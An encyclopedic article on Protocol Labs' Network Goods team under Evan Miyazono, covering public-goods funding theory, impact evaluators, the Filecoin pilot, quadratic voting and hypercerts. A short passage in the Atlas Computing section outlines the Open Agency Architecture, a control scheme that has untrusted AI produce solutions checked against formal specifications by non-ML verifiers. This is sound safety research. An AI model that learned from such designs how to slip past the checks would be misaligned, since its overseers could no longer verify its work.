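# Protocol Labs' Network Goods team and Evan Miyazono's work on funding public goods

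## Evan Miyazono, the Network Goods team and the problem of paying for public goods

Network Goods was a team at Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS and Filecoin. IPFS is a system for sharing files without a central server, and Filecoin is a network whose members rent out disk space for a token called FIL. From about late 2021, the team, led by the applied physicist Evan Miyazono, designed and tested ways to pay for work that benefits everyone and that markets underfund. Its two main mechanisms were the impact evaluator, a repeatable procedure for measuring work, scoring it and paying according to the scores, and the hypercert, a digital certificate that records who did what work, when, and with what claimed impact.

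### Free riding and open-source code

A public good is something that people cannot easily keep others from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the textbook example. Open-source code is also a public good, since anyone may copy it without diminishing the original. The team uses the term "network goods" for public and shared goods that a network of users and builders depends on.

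Suppose a hundred Filecoin storage companies all run a program with a bug, and fixing it would cost $20,000 and save each company $1,000. The fix is worth making because it would save them $100,000 in total, but no single company will spend $20,000 to save $1,000. Even if they agree to chip in $200 each, any one of them does better by keeping its $200 and hoping the other ninety-nine will pay for the fix, because it gets the repaired program either way. Economists call this free riding.

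Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, worked out how large the shortfall is. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain used for much of the work described here.) Spending on a public good should continue until the last dollar yields one dollar of total benefit. A private donor stops sooner, when the last dollar yields one dollar of benefit to that donor alone. With N identical beneficiaries, another dollar at that point would still yield N dollars of total benefit. A hundred identical companies would therefore stop paying for code when another dollar would still bring the group $100 of benefit. With a thousand companies, that figure would be $1,000.

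The usual ways of funding public goods work badly for software. Majority voting reflects the median voter's preferences, so it tends to neglect goods that matter a great deal to a small community or whose value few people understand yet. A lot of infrastructure code fits both descriptions. Ordinary matching schemes, such as New York City's six-to-one match for small campaign donations, multiply every gift by the same factor and leave the basic problem unsolved. Charging for access raises money but excludes users who would cost almost nothing to serve.

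Protocol Labs had run into this problem with IPFS. After Miyazono visited Taiwan in November 2022, da0, a local group interested in blockchain and the commons, described the company's reasoning in *打造沙盒之島* ("Building a Sandbox Island"). IPFS had clearly created a lot of value, da0 wrote, but nobody could see how to capture it, and a usage fee might have limited what IPFS could do for the industry. The company therefore looked for other ways to fund public goods.

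Unlike IPFS, Filecoin has a token, which slightly changes the incentives to fund shared software. If better code brings more customers to the network, demand for FIL may rise, and everyone who holds FIL gains without charging anybody for the code. A company with a stake in the network then has a reason to pay for shared software. Every other holder has the same reason, but each would prefer that somebody else paid. The free-rider problem therefore recurs among token holders, although the network can at least use the token to pay for the work.

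### Retroactive funding, quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Three existing ideas recur in the team's work and in the funding rounds around it. One is retroactive funding, which means paying for work after its value can be seen, instead of on the strength of a proposal. Most people in the field cite the case for it that Jinglan Wang and co-authors, working with Buterin, made in a proposal published on 20 July 2021 on the blog of Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Gitcoin's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, an entry in a catalogue of funding mechanisms, credits the idea to Buterin and Karl Floersch and reduces it to the claim that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful.

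This is hard to dispute as an argument about information. A committee reading proposals has to guess whether a project will be finished and whether anyone will then use it. Two years later, it can check both. It must still judge how much the result was worth and how much of the credit belongs to this project rather than to related ones, and hindsight helps less with those questions.

The builders need money to live on during the intervening two years. Under the 2021 proposal, a "Results Oracle", an organisation run by its members' votes, would hand out rewards for past work. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the proposal noted that paying the reward through a token belonging to the project would in effect create a prediction market. Early backers buy the token at a price that reflects what they expect the Oracle to pay later, and the builders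 live on the proceeds. The job of forecasting moves from a grants committee to investors, who lose money when they are wrong.

Quadratic voting addresses a different weakness, which is that an ordinary ballot doesn't record how much a voter cares. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes for one option takes v² credits, so two votes take 4 credits and ten take 100. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes for a single project or five for each of four. Each extra vote for the same project takes more credits than the last (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on), so voters do best to stop on each project when the next vote is no longer worth the credits. The number of votes then roughly tracks the strength of the preference. The economist Glen Weyl proposed a version with real money in 2012, and Steven Lalley and Weyl later proved that it leads to approximately optimal decisions in large populations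 under standard assumptions. Quadratic voting needs a fixed list of options, which somebody has to draw up.

Quadratic funding, the subject of the 2018 paper, drops that requirement. Anyone may propose a project, people donate to the ones they value, and a sponsor tops up the donations. If the donors give c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the project's total is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

or an amount proportional to that. A hundred donors of $1 each produce (100 × 1)² = 10,000 units. One donor of $100 produces (√100)² = 100 units. Both projects raised the same $100, and the one with broad support ends up with a hundred times as much, before the sponsor scales the figures to fit the matching pool.

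The square roots in the formula lead donors to fund a project up to the point where spending on a public good ought to stop. A donor who values the project at V(F) chooses the gift c that maximizes V(F) − c. If S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, a small extra gift from this donor raises F by S/√c times its own size, so the donor stops when the marginal benefit V′(F) has fallen to √c/S. Across all donors, these marginal benefits sum to exactly 1, which is the condition for the right level of spending. With a hundred one-dollar donors, each extra cent raises F by a dollar, which cancels the hundredfold shortfall that free riding would otherwise cause.

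The proof assumes that donors act independently, that they know what the project is worth to them, and that somebody covers the whole gap between donations and totals, which for the popular project above is $9,900 on $100 of gifts. Real matching pools are seldom that large, and once the sponsor scales the totals down, the result is no longer the ideal one. Buterin and colleagues also assume that the sponsor can tell real people apart. If it can't, the donor with $100 can open a hundred accounts, give $1 from each, and turn $100 into $10,000. Collusion among real people works in the same way, and the paper treats it as a problem for variants of the design to address.

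### Miyazono and the team

Miyazono took two degrees in materials science at Stanford, in 2010 and 2011, and then a doctorate in applied physics at Caltech. His thesis, *Nanophotonic Resonators for Optical Quantum Memories based on Rare-Earth-Doped Materials* (2017), concerns devices for storing quantum information carried by light. He joined Protocol Labs the same year, according to the podcast MoneyNeverSleeps (2024). A biography at Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, attributes the move to "a desire to build systems that affect real people".

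Miyazono led research at Protocol Labs and, according to Schmidt Sciences, established its research grants programme. The programme's open grants totalled more than $1 million in 2022, and Protocol Labs paused them in January 2023.

It is unclear exactly when he moved to Network Goods. da0, writing after the Taiwan visit, said the team had started about a year earlier, which would be late 2021. That fits the date of the first Funding the Commons workshop, November 2021. In *Funding the Commons* (2022), Protocol Labs credited the second workshop, in March 2022, to "the Network Goods team". Yet the podcast Green Pill (2022) introduced Miyazono that June as head of research. By October the conference Devcon listed him as leader of Network Goods and former leader of research, but a Protocol Labs post from February 2023 still called him "Research Team Lead". The two jobs probably overlapped for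 a while.

The team's name is no tidier. Three labels appear in the company's publications:

- Network Goods was the broadest. Protocol Labs, in a guide to its research, described a team working on incentives and funding for public goods, with side interests in the science of science and in tools for researchers.
- Network Funding appears in Protocol Labs' *Generalized Impact Evaluators, A year of experiments and theory*, the January 2023 announcement of the white paper on impact evaluators. The company filed the same post under Network Goods, so this was most likely a group within the team or another name for it.
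- Network Research worked on science in particular: how to align researchers with their funders, and how to make research notes easier to share. With Protocol Labs' *New directions in Network Research* (2023) the company retired the name that March and carried on the work under Network Goods.

The parent organisation, Protocol Labs Research, did not last much longer. In a farewell post in May 2024, Protocol Labs (2024) wrote that the research organisation "may no longer exist as an organisation", though several of its groups continued as separate teams.

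Convergent Research, where Miyazono now works, calls Network Goods a venture studio (a group that starts new organisations in-house) and credits it with launching three for-profits and two non-profits. It does not name them, and the other public biographies do not establish which organisations they were. The Hypercerts Foundation, which became the independent home of the hypercerts protocol with some support from Protocol Labs, is very likely one of the non-profits. Schmidt Sciences lists five "special projects" that Miyazono directed: Hypercerts, Funding the Commons, gov4git (a governance tool for open-source projects), Discourse Graphs and the Open Agency Architecture proposal. These cannot be assumed to be the same five, because the last is a research proposal and nothing identifies the rest as the companies and non-profits that Network Goods launched.

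The fullest short statement of Miyazono's aims is in his biography for Devcon in October 2022. It describes Network Goods as supporting "differential technological development in support of human flourishing" with new tools for coordination and new incentives. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. A funding mechanism that solves free riding produces more of whatever people value, but to serve differential development it must also favour some inventions over others.

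Miyazono encountered this difficulty in Taiwan, when a researcher asked what would happen if China set up a ten-billion-dollar retroactive fund for overthrowing Taiwanese democracy. Someone could ask the same about a fund that rewarded terrorism. According to da0, his first answer was that such payments would at least leave a public record on the blockchain, which would help the authorities trace them. That would help with detection, but it would not make the mechanism itself more likely to fund good ends than bad ones, and whoever holds the money would still decide what counts as impact.

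He also considered the worry that putting a price on good works might spoil them. The Green Pill interview was mostly about certificates of impact and how society might look if they caught on, but near the end it covered "overfinancialization" and who captures the value. The reading list included *What Money Can't Buy*, a book on the moral limits of markets.

### Atlas Computing

In October 2023 Miyazono founded Atlas Computing, a non-profit that works on AI safety. *Announcing Atlas Computing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 April 2024, puts its starting funds at nearly $1 million, mainly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks. Atlas had two staff members, Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham.

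David Dalrymple, known as davidad, is the link with Miyazono's earlier job at Protocol Labs. He worked closely with Miyazono there and gave the first public presentation of the hypercerts research, in March 2022. He also developed the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for getting useful work out of powerful AI without having to trust it. People first write down what a safe result must look like. An AI system then produces candidate solutions, each with evidence that it meets the specification, and a separate program that uses no machine learning checks the evidence. Dalrymple took the idea to ARIA, a British government research agency, as the Safeguarded AI programme. In December 2023, *Atlas Computing* (Lakin, 2023) still described Atlas as the intended home of the architecture. By April 2024, Atlas and Safeguarded AI were separate efforts; Dalrymple did not work for Atlas, and Atlas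 had no money from ARIA.

Atlas took on the nearer, more practical part of the plan, starting with formal specifications, which state what a program must do precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that the program does it. Few people can write them, and a proof is only as good as the specification it relies on. In July 2024, Miyazono used his newsletter to release a report with the Topos Institute on AI tools that could help (Miyazono, 2024, *Atlas Computing updates*). A later grant from Schmidt Sciences paid for a prototype that generates, reviews and validates specifications, beginning with plain-language descriptions of cryptography. The announcement describes such tools as "asymmetrically risk-reducing", which is the same idea as differential technological development.

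Atlas Computing changed some of its early plans. By February 2024 it had already made a proposed competition in forecasting the toxicity of chemicals a lower priority. Its work on hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips became a separate company, Earendil. In August 2025 Atlas Computing reported that it had gained its own charitable status and that Miyazono had become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up focused research organisations. He took much of the work on formal verification and hardware with him.

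As of 2026, he holds that fellowship and still runs Atlas, which now designs new organisations to deal with neglected risks from AI. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2026) says the method is to start from a problem, design the solution most likely to work, and only then recruit people to carry it out. Convergent Research's *Incubated Founder*, a job advertisement for the programme, gives recruits six months to two years to turn a problem in securing AI infrastructure into a plan, with a target of around $10 million for the initial grant. Retroactive funders instead promise to pay for results and let builders decide what to attempt. Miyazono says he took the new approach because grantmakers tell him they cannot find enough organisations able to solve the problems they most want to fund.

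## Impact evaluators: the framework and its first trials

The impact evaluator was Network Goods' most general scheme for paying by results. According to Protocol Labs, the company's founder, Juan Benet, coined the term with Miyazono. *Generalized Impact Evaluators*, a white paper the team published in January 2023, sets out the theory. It focuses mainly on public goods work that might turn out to be either very valuable or worthless. The team had run a year of small trials by the time the paper appeared, so it had some results when it wrote the theory.

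### Scope, measurement, evaluation, reward

An impact evaluator has four parts, written IE = {r, e, m, S}, and the reward it pays is

R = r(e(m(S)))

The formula works from the inside out. In its summary of the paper, LXDAO, a community that supports open-source work on Ethereum, defines the parts as follows. The scope, S, sets who is eligible, which of their actions or outcomes count, and over what period. The measurement function, m, collects data within that scope on an indicator that the designer has paired with an objective. The evaluation function, e, turns the data into a score for each participant. People, organisations or a program can do the scoring, and if several do, the final score is a weighted sum. The reward function, r, converts scores into money or recognition, and then the cycle repeats.

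Benet's shorthand for an impact evaluator was a loop that, in each round, measures "the world", evaluates the measurement and pays a reward. Ceramic, a project that builds a shared database for blockchain applications, reproduced this description in a call for grant applications. In the white paper, the loop measures a declared scope instead of "the world". If that scope covers merged code but not translation or user support, people get nothing for translating or helping users, however careful the scoring.

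Repetition matters because a payment for finished work could have motivated that work only if somebody expected it. The payment can influence what people do next only if they believe another round is coming. *Light lit review on Hypercerts and Impact Evaluators*, a set of readers' notes on the paper, likewise says that contributors can coordinate around an evaluator only if they trust it to last.

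### Bitcoin and a panel of experts

Bitcoin mining fits the formula well. Miners run computers that guess at the answer to a puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner finds a valid answer, adds a block of transactions to the ledger and collects newly issued coins. The scope is the Bitcoin network over one such interval. The measurement is each miner's hash rate, the number of guesses its machines make per second. The evaluation is the miner's chance of producing the next block, which equals its share of the total hash rate. The reward is the new coins. A miner with 2% of the total hash rate can expect 2% of the new coins, which at 3.125 bitcoins per block and 144 blocks a day comes to 9 bitcoins a day. Nobody has to measure hash rates directly, because miners with more machines win more often.

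Because the rule is so clear, miners can predict their income well enough to borrow against it, and according to LXDAO's summary, loans and other financing for mining are abundant. Miners therefore largely avoid the wait for money that other builders face under retroactive funding.

Most public goods have no metric like a hash rate. The paper's example for these is a round that rewarded contributions to IPFS over twelve months. Community members suggested contributions, and the organisers trimmed the list to about 30 projects. Fifteen experts, whose identities the organisers had checked, then scored the projects by quadratic voting, in which v votes cost v² credits. Each project received a share of a fixed amount of FIL in proportion to its score. The team concluded that such a round works best with 15 to 25 experts and 20 to 40 projects, and should take each expert no more than an hour.

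LXDAO's summary compares these two cases with DocsDocs, a trial that rewarded projects for writing documentation:

| Evaluator | Set-up cost | Running cost | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | High | Low | Low |
| Expert vote on IPFS projects | Low | High | High |
| DocsDocs | Medium | Low | Medium |

An organiser can assemble a panel in weeks and change its instructions for the next round, but has to secure the experts' time again for every round. A formula takes a long time to get right, then runs with almost no further work, even if it is wrong. Bitcoin's "low" running cost covers only the judging and excludes the miners' electricity.

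### Dividing the money

The simplest reward function splits a fixed pool in proportion to scores. This caps the funder's spending but makes contributors rivals, because anyone who helps another team fix a bug raises that team's score and shrinks their own share.

One answer in the white paper is to let the pool grow when the group does well. Suppose an evaluator releases 500 FIL in a normal round and 800 FIL if the whole network reaches a usage target. A team that works alone and earns 20% of the smaller pool gets 100 FIL. If it helps the network reach the target and its share falls to 15%, it gets 120 FIL. The paper's preferred source for the extra money is the value the work creates. A network that pays in its own token, as Filecoin does, already has a rough version of this, because its reserve gains value whenever the token does.

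The paper also suggests a minimum and a maximum reward per participant. A minimum makes applying worthwhile for small contributors, and a maximum limits the damage from one badly inflated score. But both give participants a reason to split their work into several entries. With a minimum of 10 FIL, a team that enters one project as five collects at least 50 FIL, and a team that has reached the maximum can get around it in the same way. A low maximum also works against the paper's main purpose, which was to reward rare projects that have a huge payoff. According to LXDAO's summary, the paper considers it reasonable to waste up to about 10% of rewards.

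### The Filecoin pilot

The team's first full trial took place in spring 2022. Frehlich (2022), in *A Public Goods Experiment on Filecoin*, described it as a test of whether experts could usefully judge open-source contributions in under an hour each. It covered pull requests (proposed changes to code) by people Protocol Labs was not already paying, which maintainers had merged into certain Filecoin repositories between 1 January and 31 March 2022. Of the twenty-two that qualified, seventeen were for Lotus, the main program for running a Filecoin node, three were for its documentation and two were for the Filecoin virtual machine, which runs programs on the network.

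Six people from Protocol Labs and 12 Filecoin storage providers voted. More than three-quarters of the storage providers the team invited either voted or sent useful feedback. None of the voters named in the report is among the authors it credits, so voters do not seem to have rewarded themselves.

The team paid out 600 FIL, an average of 27 FIL per pull request. It converted rewards at the average FIL price over the month to 25 May 2022. FIL fell from the high teens to about $8 over that period, so the rewards were worth very roughly $5,000 to $11,000 in total. The team also spent $15,000 on a voting platform and put in about 120 hours of work, 100 of them setting up the round and the rest voting.

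Most of this was a one-time expense, and the platform became open source, so a repeat would have been much cheaper. But even without the $15,000, 120 hours comes to more than five hours of administration per pull request. Some of the pull requests were small, and their code may have taken less time than that to write.

Frehlich also found that the team had set the rewards too high. Before launch, it had fixed the size of the pool by estimating the hours each pull request took, applying a standard contractor's rate and adding a rough judgement of impact. It later removed the roughly half of the pull requests whose authors Protocol Labs had already rewarded. The remaining contributions were fewer and smaller, so the reward for each was disproportionately large. Frehlich proposed filtering the pull requests first, reviewing more of the work in detail and asking the maintainers to help size the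 pool, because they wanted a larger part in the process than the team had expected.

Changing the order of the steps would fix the arithmetic, but not the harder problem that the overall budget depended mostly on effort, when the scheme was meant to pay for impact. The team asked voters only how to divide the pool and set the total itself, largely from hours worked. A ten-minute fix that saved every storage provider a day of downtime would have added very little to the pool.

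The team chose not to repeat the experiment on these repositories. It expected efficiency to improve with practice but wanted to spend its time on larger programmes, where the same overhead would be a smaller share of the money. It also doubted that it was wise to pay only for pull requests, because people contribute to open-source projects in many other ways.

### Why quadratic votes flatten rewards

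Frehlich's other complaint was about the vote itself. Quadratic voting did poorly where value followed a power law, meaning that a few contributions accounted for most of the benefit. Suppose one voter divides 100 credits among five projects:

| Project | Credits | Share of credits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 64% | 8 | 44% |
| B | 25 | 25% | 5 | 28% |
| C | 9 | 9% | 3 | 17% |
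| D | 1 | 1% | 1 | 6% |
| E | 1 | 1% | 1 | 6% |

If everyone voted like this in a 600 FIL round, project A would get 267 FIL instead of 384, while D and E would get 33 each instead of 6.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the voter meant. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, a voter who wants to maximise the sum of value times votes should cast votes in proportion to value. On this reading, the voter in the table thinks A is worth eight times as much as E, and the payout is exactly right. The payout is too even only if the voter treated the credits as money and wanted A to get 64% of the payout.

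People new to the system could easily do the latter. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes quadratic voting as leading voters to spread their tokens in proportion to their true valuations. If voters did that under the payout rule the paper analyses, rewards would be more even than the valuations, because each project's share is based on the sum of the square roots of its tokens. Frehlich does not separate the two explanations, so the pilot does not show how much of the problem came from the formula and how much from the instructions.

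Because the pool is fixed, every vote for a mediocre project takes some money away from better ones. A strategic voter who wanted the most valuable work to get the most money would therefore give below-average projects nothing, which would make rewards steeper. Experts who feel they should give every deserving project something make rewards flatter.

One fix is to square each project's vote total before dividing the pool. If every voter cast the ballot above, A's share would return to 64%. Squaring a sum of square roots gives the quadratic funding formula, one of the two alternatives Frehlich said the team would investigate. The other was a modified form of quadratic voting.

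### The IPFS rounds and DocsDocs

The larger programme was the IPFS Implementations Fund, which was to give out grants over 24 months and distribute part of the money through impact evaluators. Its first evaluation was the expert round that became the white paper's case study. Network Goods asked the experts to identify the most valuable contributions made to IPFS between 1 October 2021 and 1 October 2022. The published description still has placeholders ("$XXM") instead of the sums.

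The team's voting program, *impact evaluator tool*, was open source and also hosted a round for people building on the Filecoin virtual machine. Queries in its documentation identify expert voters by their budget of 100 credits. With about 30 projects on the list, an expert who gives every project at least one whole vote can give a single favourite at most eight, or 22% of the expert's votes. To favour one project more strongly, the expert has to leave some others with no votes.

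In April 2023 the fund replaced the experts with builders as evaluators. On its *Impact Evaluator* page for the round, Network Goods invited builders to submit projects by 4 April and then, from 6 to 11 April, to vote on other people's contributions over the previous six months. The team planned to announce the results in Brussels on 15 April. According to LXDAO's summary, the plan had been to hold evaluations every six months and make them more quantitative each time. The builders' round kept to that schedule but still relied on votes.

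Builders know the work well and don't need to be recruited, which solves part of the cost problem. But they also have a stake in the outcome. Yu and colleagues show how two voters who each care about a single project can gain by trading votes. If each has 100 credits and spends them all on their own favourite, each project gets 10 votes. If both instead put 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14 votes, √2 times as many. Experts on a panel can do this too, but builders competing for the same money have more reason to. The descriptions of the two rounds cover the rules but not the payments, so they don't show whether voters traded or whether builders and experts would have chosen different winners.

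DocsDocs was an attempt to evaluate projects without a panel. Over three months, projects qualified by publishing documentation and gathering feedback on it through a small survey on the page, then submitted links as proof. They were scored by net promoter score, the percentage of respondents who would strongly recommend something minus the percentage who would not. If 50 out of 100 respondents are enthusiastic and 20 are unhappy, the score is 30.

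The survey tool reduced noise in the data, according to LXDAO's summary, but the team concluded that a program should be able to verify the work and that the method needs a critical mass of participants. With only 20 respondents, one reader switching from unhappy to enthusiastic moves the score by 10 points, and a project can probably find one such reader among its friends.

### Gaming the measure

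The main criticism of impact evaluators, which applies well beyond DocsDocs, is that they pay for what they measure, so people will supply the measure whether or not the benefit comes with it. *Impact Evaluators*, an entry in a public notebook on funding mechanisms, cites Campbell's law, which holds that the more a number is used in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The entry's main example of harm is Bitcoin's energy use.

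Bitcoin miners can't fake a hash, and a higher hash rate does make the network more expensive to attack. But as long as new coins are worth more than the power needed to win them, miners profit from adding machines, so energy use climbs with the price of bitcoin whether or not the network needs more protection. Ceramic advises designers to choose a measure that is fairly objective and as hard to game as possible. Hash rate meets that standard about as well as any measure could, but strongly rewarding it as a proxy for security still caused harm because it leaves out the electricity used.

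The white paper's own defence is to use several objectives at once, which makes it harder to do well by exploiting one of them. The notebook has a longer list of remedies:

- Run several scoring methods on the same data and let people choose among the results.
- Start with small communities that know their own work, and give each evaluator an end date.
- Let participants report problems with a measure, and correct it in the next round.
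- Ask judges which of two projects did more good, instead of asking for scores.
- Allow anyone to copy the criteria and change them, so that no single group controls the definition of impact.

Nearly all of these bring people back into the process, and human judgement was the most laborious part of the Filecoin pilot. Thirty projects make 435 possible pairs, so a panel of 15 would need to make 29 comparisons each to cover every pair once. Automated scoring still depends on human judgement. *Implementing Generalized Impact Evaluators Through Network-Based Attribution* proposes passing scores through a graph of contributions and endorsements, much as search engines rank web pages, but somebody must still decide how much an endorsement from each kind of participant counts. The notebook concludes that no fix is permanent, since every new rule gives some group a reason to break it.

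Other critics doubt that a numerical target is the right starting point. In their notes, the readers compare the white paper with Govrn, a tool for recording contributions to online organisations. They argue that targets suit clear-cut cases, while impact in real communities is mostly subjective. Govrn lets members value one another's work by their own goals. This avoids the risk of setting a bad target, but it is just as open to friends voting for friends.

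### The 2025 retreat and a new name

Work on the framework continued after Miyazono left to work on AI safety. In July and August 2025, people from Protocol Labs, the Ethereum Foundation and the environmental group GainForest led a two-week Impact Evaluator Research Retreat in Iceland. According to Beacon Labs' *Impact Evaluator Research Retreat 2025 Participation Report*, 25 people from 17 countries took part, and each had to produce a paper or a prototype. Beacon Labs contributed ScaffoldIE, which lets a funder run several evaluators with different strategies and adjust how much money goes through each. This is close to the notebook's first remedy. Other participants analysed donor behaviour in Gitcoin's rounds and modelled the evaluator as a public goods game.

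Some of those present wanted to rename the idea MERIT, for "measure, evaluate, reward and iterate". Beacon Labs explains that "impact evaluator" sounds like a person or organisation that evaluates impact. *A Collection of MER-Iters*, a working note that uses a similar name, gives another reason: in research and policy, "impact evaluation" already means a study of what a programme caused. The note applies its own definition to eBay ratings, credit scores, university rankings and elections. Such a broad category is useful for comparing designs, but fitting the definition doesn't show that a design works.

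*Measuring the Invisible* (2026) is an impact evaluation in the usual sense, a causal study. It estimates the effect of the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder of open-source software, by using a statistical method called generalized synthetic control to estimate how funded projects would have fared without the money. An impact evaluator scores work and pays for it, and doesn't have to estimate the effect of its own payments. A causal study of the Filecoin pilot would test whether people contributed more or better code because they had heard about the 600 FIL. Frehlich listed additional future contributions as "TBD", and the team held no further round on those repositories, so contributors had little to respond to.

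## Hypercerts, research grants and tools for coordinating research

Anyone who pays for past work needs a record of who did it and who should get the money. Hypercerts were the team's attempt at such a record. The idea of turning good works into something people can own is older. Paul Christiano, a researcher now best known for his work on AI, proposed certificates of impact in 2014 and tested them a year later with Katja Grace in a project called the Impact Purchase. Owen Cotton-Barratt spoke about the certificates at the first Funding the Commons workshop, a few months before Dalrymple presented the team's own version. Holke Brammer later led the hypercerts project. The white paper by the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) takes part of its argument from a blog post he wrote in 2022, and he was still giving the Foundation's conference talks in 2025.

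### What a certificate records

A hypercert has six fields. A group that protects a patch of forest might fill them in like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Contributors | The forest group |
| Scope of work | Protecting 200 trees |
| Time of work | 1 January to 31 December 2022 |
| Scope of impact | All |
| Time of impact | 1 January 2022 onwards |
| Rights of the owners | Public display of support |

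A hypercert has no field for the size of the impact. A group may publish its own estimate that its trees removed 5 tons of carbon dioxide, and an auditor who finds some of the trees unhealthy may estimate 4 tons. Both estimates remain public, and funders decide which to believe.

The simpler way for owners to divide a hypercert is to sell shares. The forest group could give a funder 10% and keep 90% for later buyers, with each share a separate token on a blockchain. The group can also split the claim itself, for instance by separating the trees' effect on carbon dioxide from their other effects. It could then sell one certificate to a buyer of carbon credits and the other to a funder who cares about wildlife. The rules forbid using a split to exclude negative impacts.

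The protocol also lets owners merge certificates, which makes sense when several pieces of work add up to one useful product. It permits no other changes, so nobody can withdraw a claim. To prove they are the final buyer, an owner can retire a certificate by sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it. The creator can also restrict resale from the start.

No two hypercerts should cover the same work, or somebody could sell the same right to a reward twice. The protocol can't prevent overlaps, because anyone can create hypercerts on any blockchain that supports them. One person might describe the work as "IPFS" and another might give the address of the IPFS code. The Foundation planned search tools that would reveal such overlaps, but evaluators would still have to work out who deserved the credit.

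### Early funders, later funders and evaluators

In early 2022 ProjectTogether, a Berlin non-profit, diverted resources from other projects to help refugees from Ukraine, and funders paid for the work afterwards. Protocol Labs used the case to introduce hypercerts. ProjectTogether could wait for the money because it had other resources. A group without such resources could sell part of its hypercert to an early funder, who hopes to resell it to a later funder once the results are known.

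For example, a project's certificate might have a 50% chance of selling in full to a later funder for $200,000 and a 50% chance of not selling. The expected price is $100,000, so 30% of the certificate is worth $30,000 to an early funder who is risk-neutral (cares only about the average result). If the later funder buys, the early funder gets $60,000 and the team gets $140,000 for the 70% it kept. If nobody buys, the early funder loses the $30,000 it paid, but the team has had that money to work with. An early funder who dislikes risk would offer less, and one who also wants the project to happen might offer more.

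Evaluators can work at either stage. Scouts help early funders find promising projects, and auditors tell later funders what the projects achieved. Protocol Labs expected these auditors to be franker than people who report on grants, because a later funder still has to decide what to buy and can't rely on an auditor who praises everything. Once a grant is spent, neither the funder nor the recipient wants to hear that it failed.

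That is a good argument about buyers, but the team and its early backers still own the certificate and gain from a high rating. It therefore matters a lot who pays the auditor. The Foundation compares professional evaluators to financial rating agencies, which mostly earn their fees from the issuers they rate.

Waiting for results is also useful only if the outcome is uncertain. If everyone already knows what a project will achieve, the Foundation recommends an ordinary grant or a bounty.

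### Harmful projects

A certificate can't be worth less than zero. Suppose the project in the illustration brings $200,000 of benefit if it succeeds but does $1 million of damage if it fails. On average it does $400,000 of net harm. Its certificate still has an expected price of $100,000, and the early funder still has reason to pay $30,000 for 30% of it.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued this on the EA Forum in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They were most worried about work on risks to human survival, where a careless experiment in machine learning or virology could do enormous damage. The Foundation's white paper gives AI safety as an example of a field that hypercerts could serve.

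Cautious buyers cannot solve the problem by declining to buy, because the price depends on whichever later funder will pay the most. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one enthusiastic funder. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought impact markets would make this weakness much worse by also rewarding reckless projects that happened to turn out well.

One proposed remedy is for later funders to pay for either the value a project could have been expected to produce at the start or the value it did produce, whichever is lower. The project above would then earn nothing even if it succeeded. The remedy works only if all the likely buyers follow the rule and can judge a project's original prospects without hindsight bias. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected many buyers to follow the simpler rule of buying whatever impact they liked.

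Denis Drescher, whose team was building an impact market, replied that prize contests already reward results however risky the attempt was, and do not routinely cause catastrophes. His team also ran its market on its own server, so it could delete a certificate or shut the market down. Hypercerts on a public blockchain lack that safeguard, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had singled out decentralized markets as especially worrying.

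Other readers suggested making teams post a deposit, which a later funder could destroy if the project did harm, or buy insurance against the damage. Either would give backers something to lose, but somebody has to impose the requirement before the work begins, and a rival market could attract traders by dropping it. One reader replied that charitable buyers would not follow the traders there. Betting against certificates for harmful projects doesn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of a $1 million payout, its certificate is worth $100,000 on average, and anyone who bets on a lower price should expect to lose money.

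The Foundation largely accepts the objection. In *Retrospective Impact Funding*, it advises against retrospective funding wherever significant harm is possible, because an open system outside government cannot impose penalties afterwards. The advice is sensible, but it relies on later buyers showing restraint, which the critics doubted they would do.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also argued that nobody should pay retroactively for work on impact markets themselves, since the prospect of a reward could bias the people deciding whether to launch one. By the end of 2023 the Foundation listed Optimism's retroactive programme among its supporters. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt did welcome experiments in dividing credit among contributors, which is part of what hypercerts do.

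### Missing buyers and evaluators

The 50% in the illustration combines the chance that the project succeeds with the chance that somebody then pays for it. If the project has a 50% chance of success but the early funder thinks there is only a 20% chance that a buyer will then appear, the 30% share is worth $6,000 instead of $30,000. One reader of the EA Forum post remarked that the whole market is a confidence game without later buyers who want the good done for its own sake.

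Announcing prizes may not be enough either. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, a blog essay on how such markets could work, argues that retroactive rewards alone mostly encourage people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Expensive projects also need early investors who believe that buyers will come later.

Protocol Labs suggested several reasons why somebody might buy hypercerts. Owning part of the credit for a cancer treatment could be prestigious, much like owning a famous painting. Funders might also buy hypercerts for past work to encourage new work. The firmest reason was an advance commitment, which an early investor could value much more easily than prestige. For example, a funder could promise to spend $5 million on biodiversity hypercerts every six months for ten years, a total of $100 million, and sign a contract to make the promise binding.

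The shortage of evaluators came up in *Workflow and incentives behind evaluating reports + negative impact*, a discussion on the project's code repository. A contributor with experience of carbon credits pointed out that Verra, which sets standards for the credits, listed only 29 accredited verifiers worldwide. The contributor proposed that projects assess themselves and that independent jurors accept or reject each assessment. This would reduce the work of evaluating each project, but the jurors would still need to know enough to spot an inflated claim.

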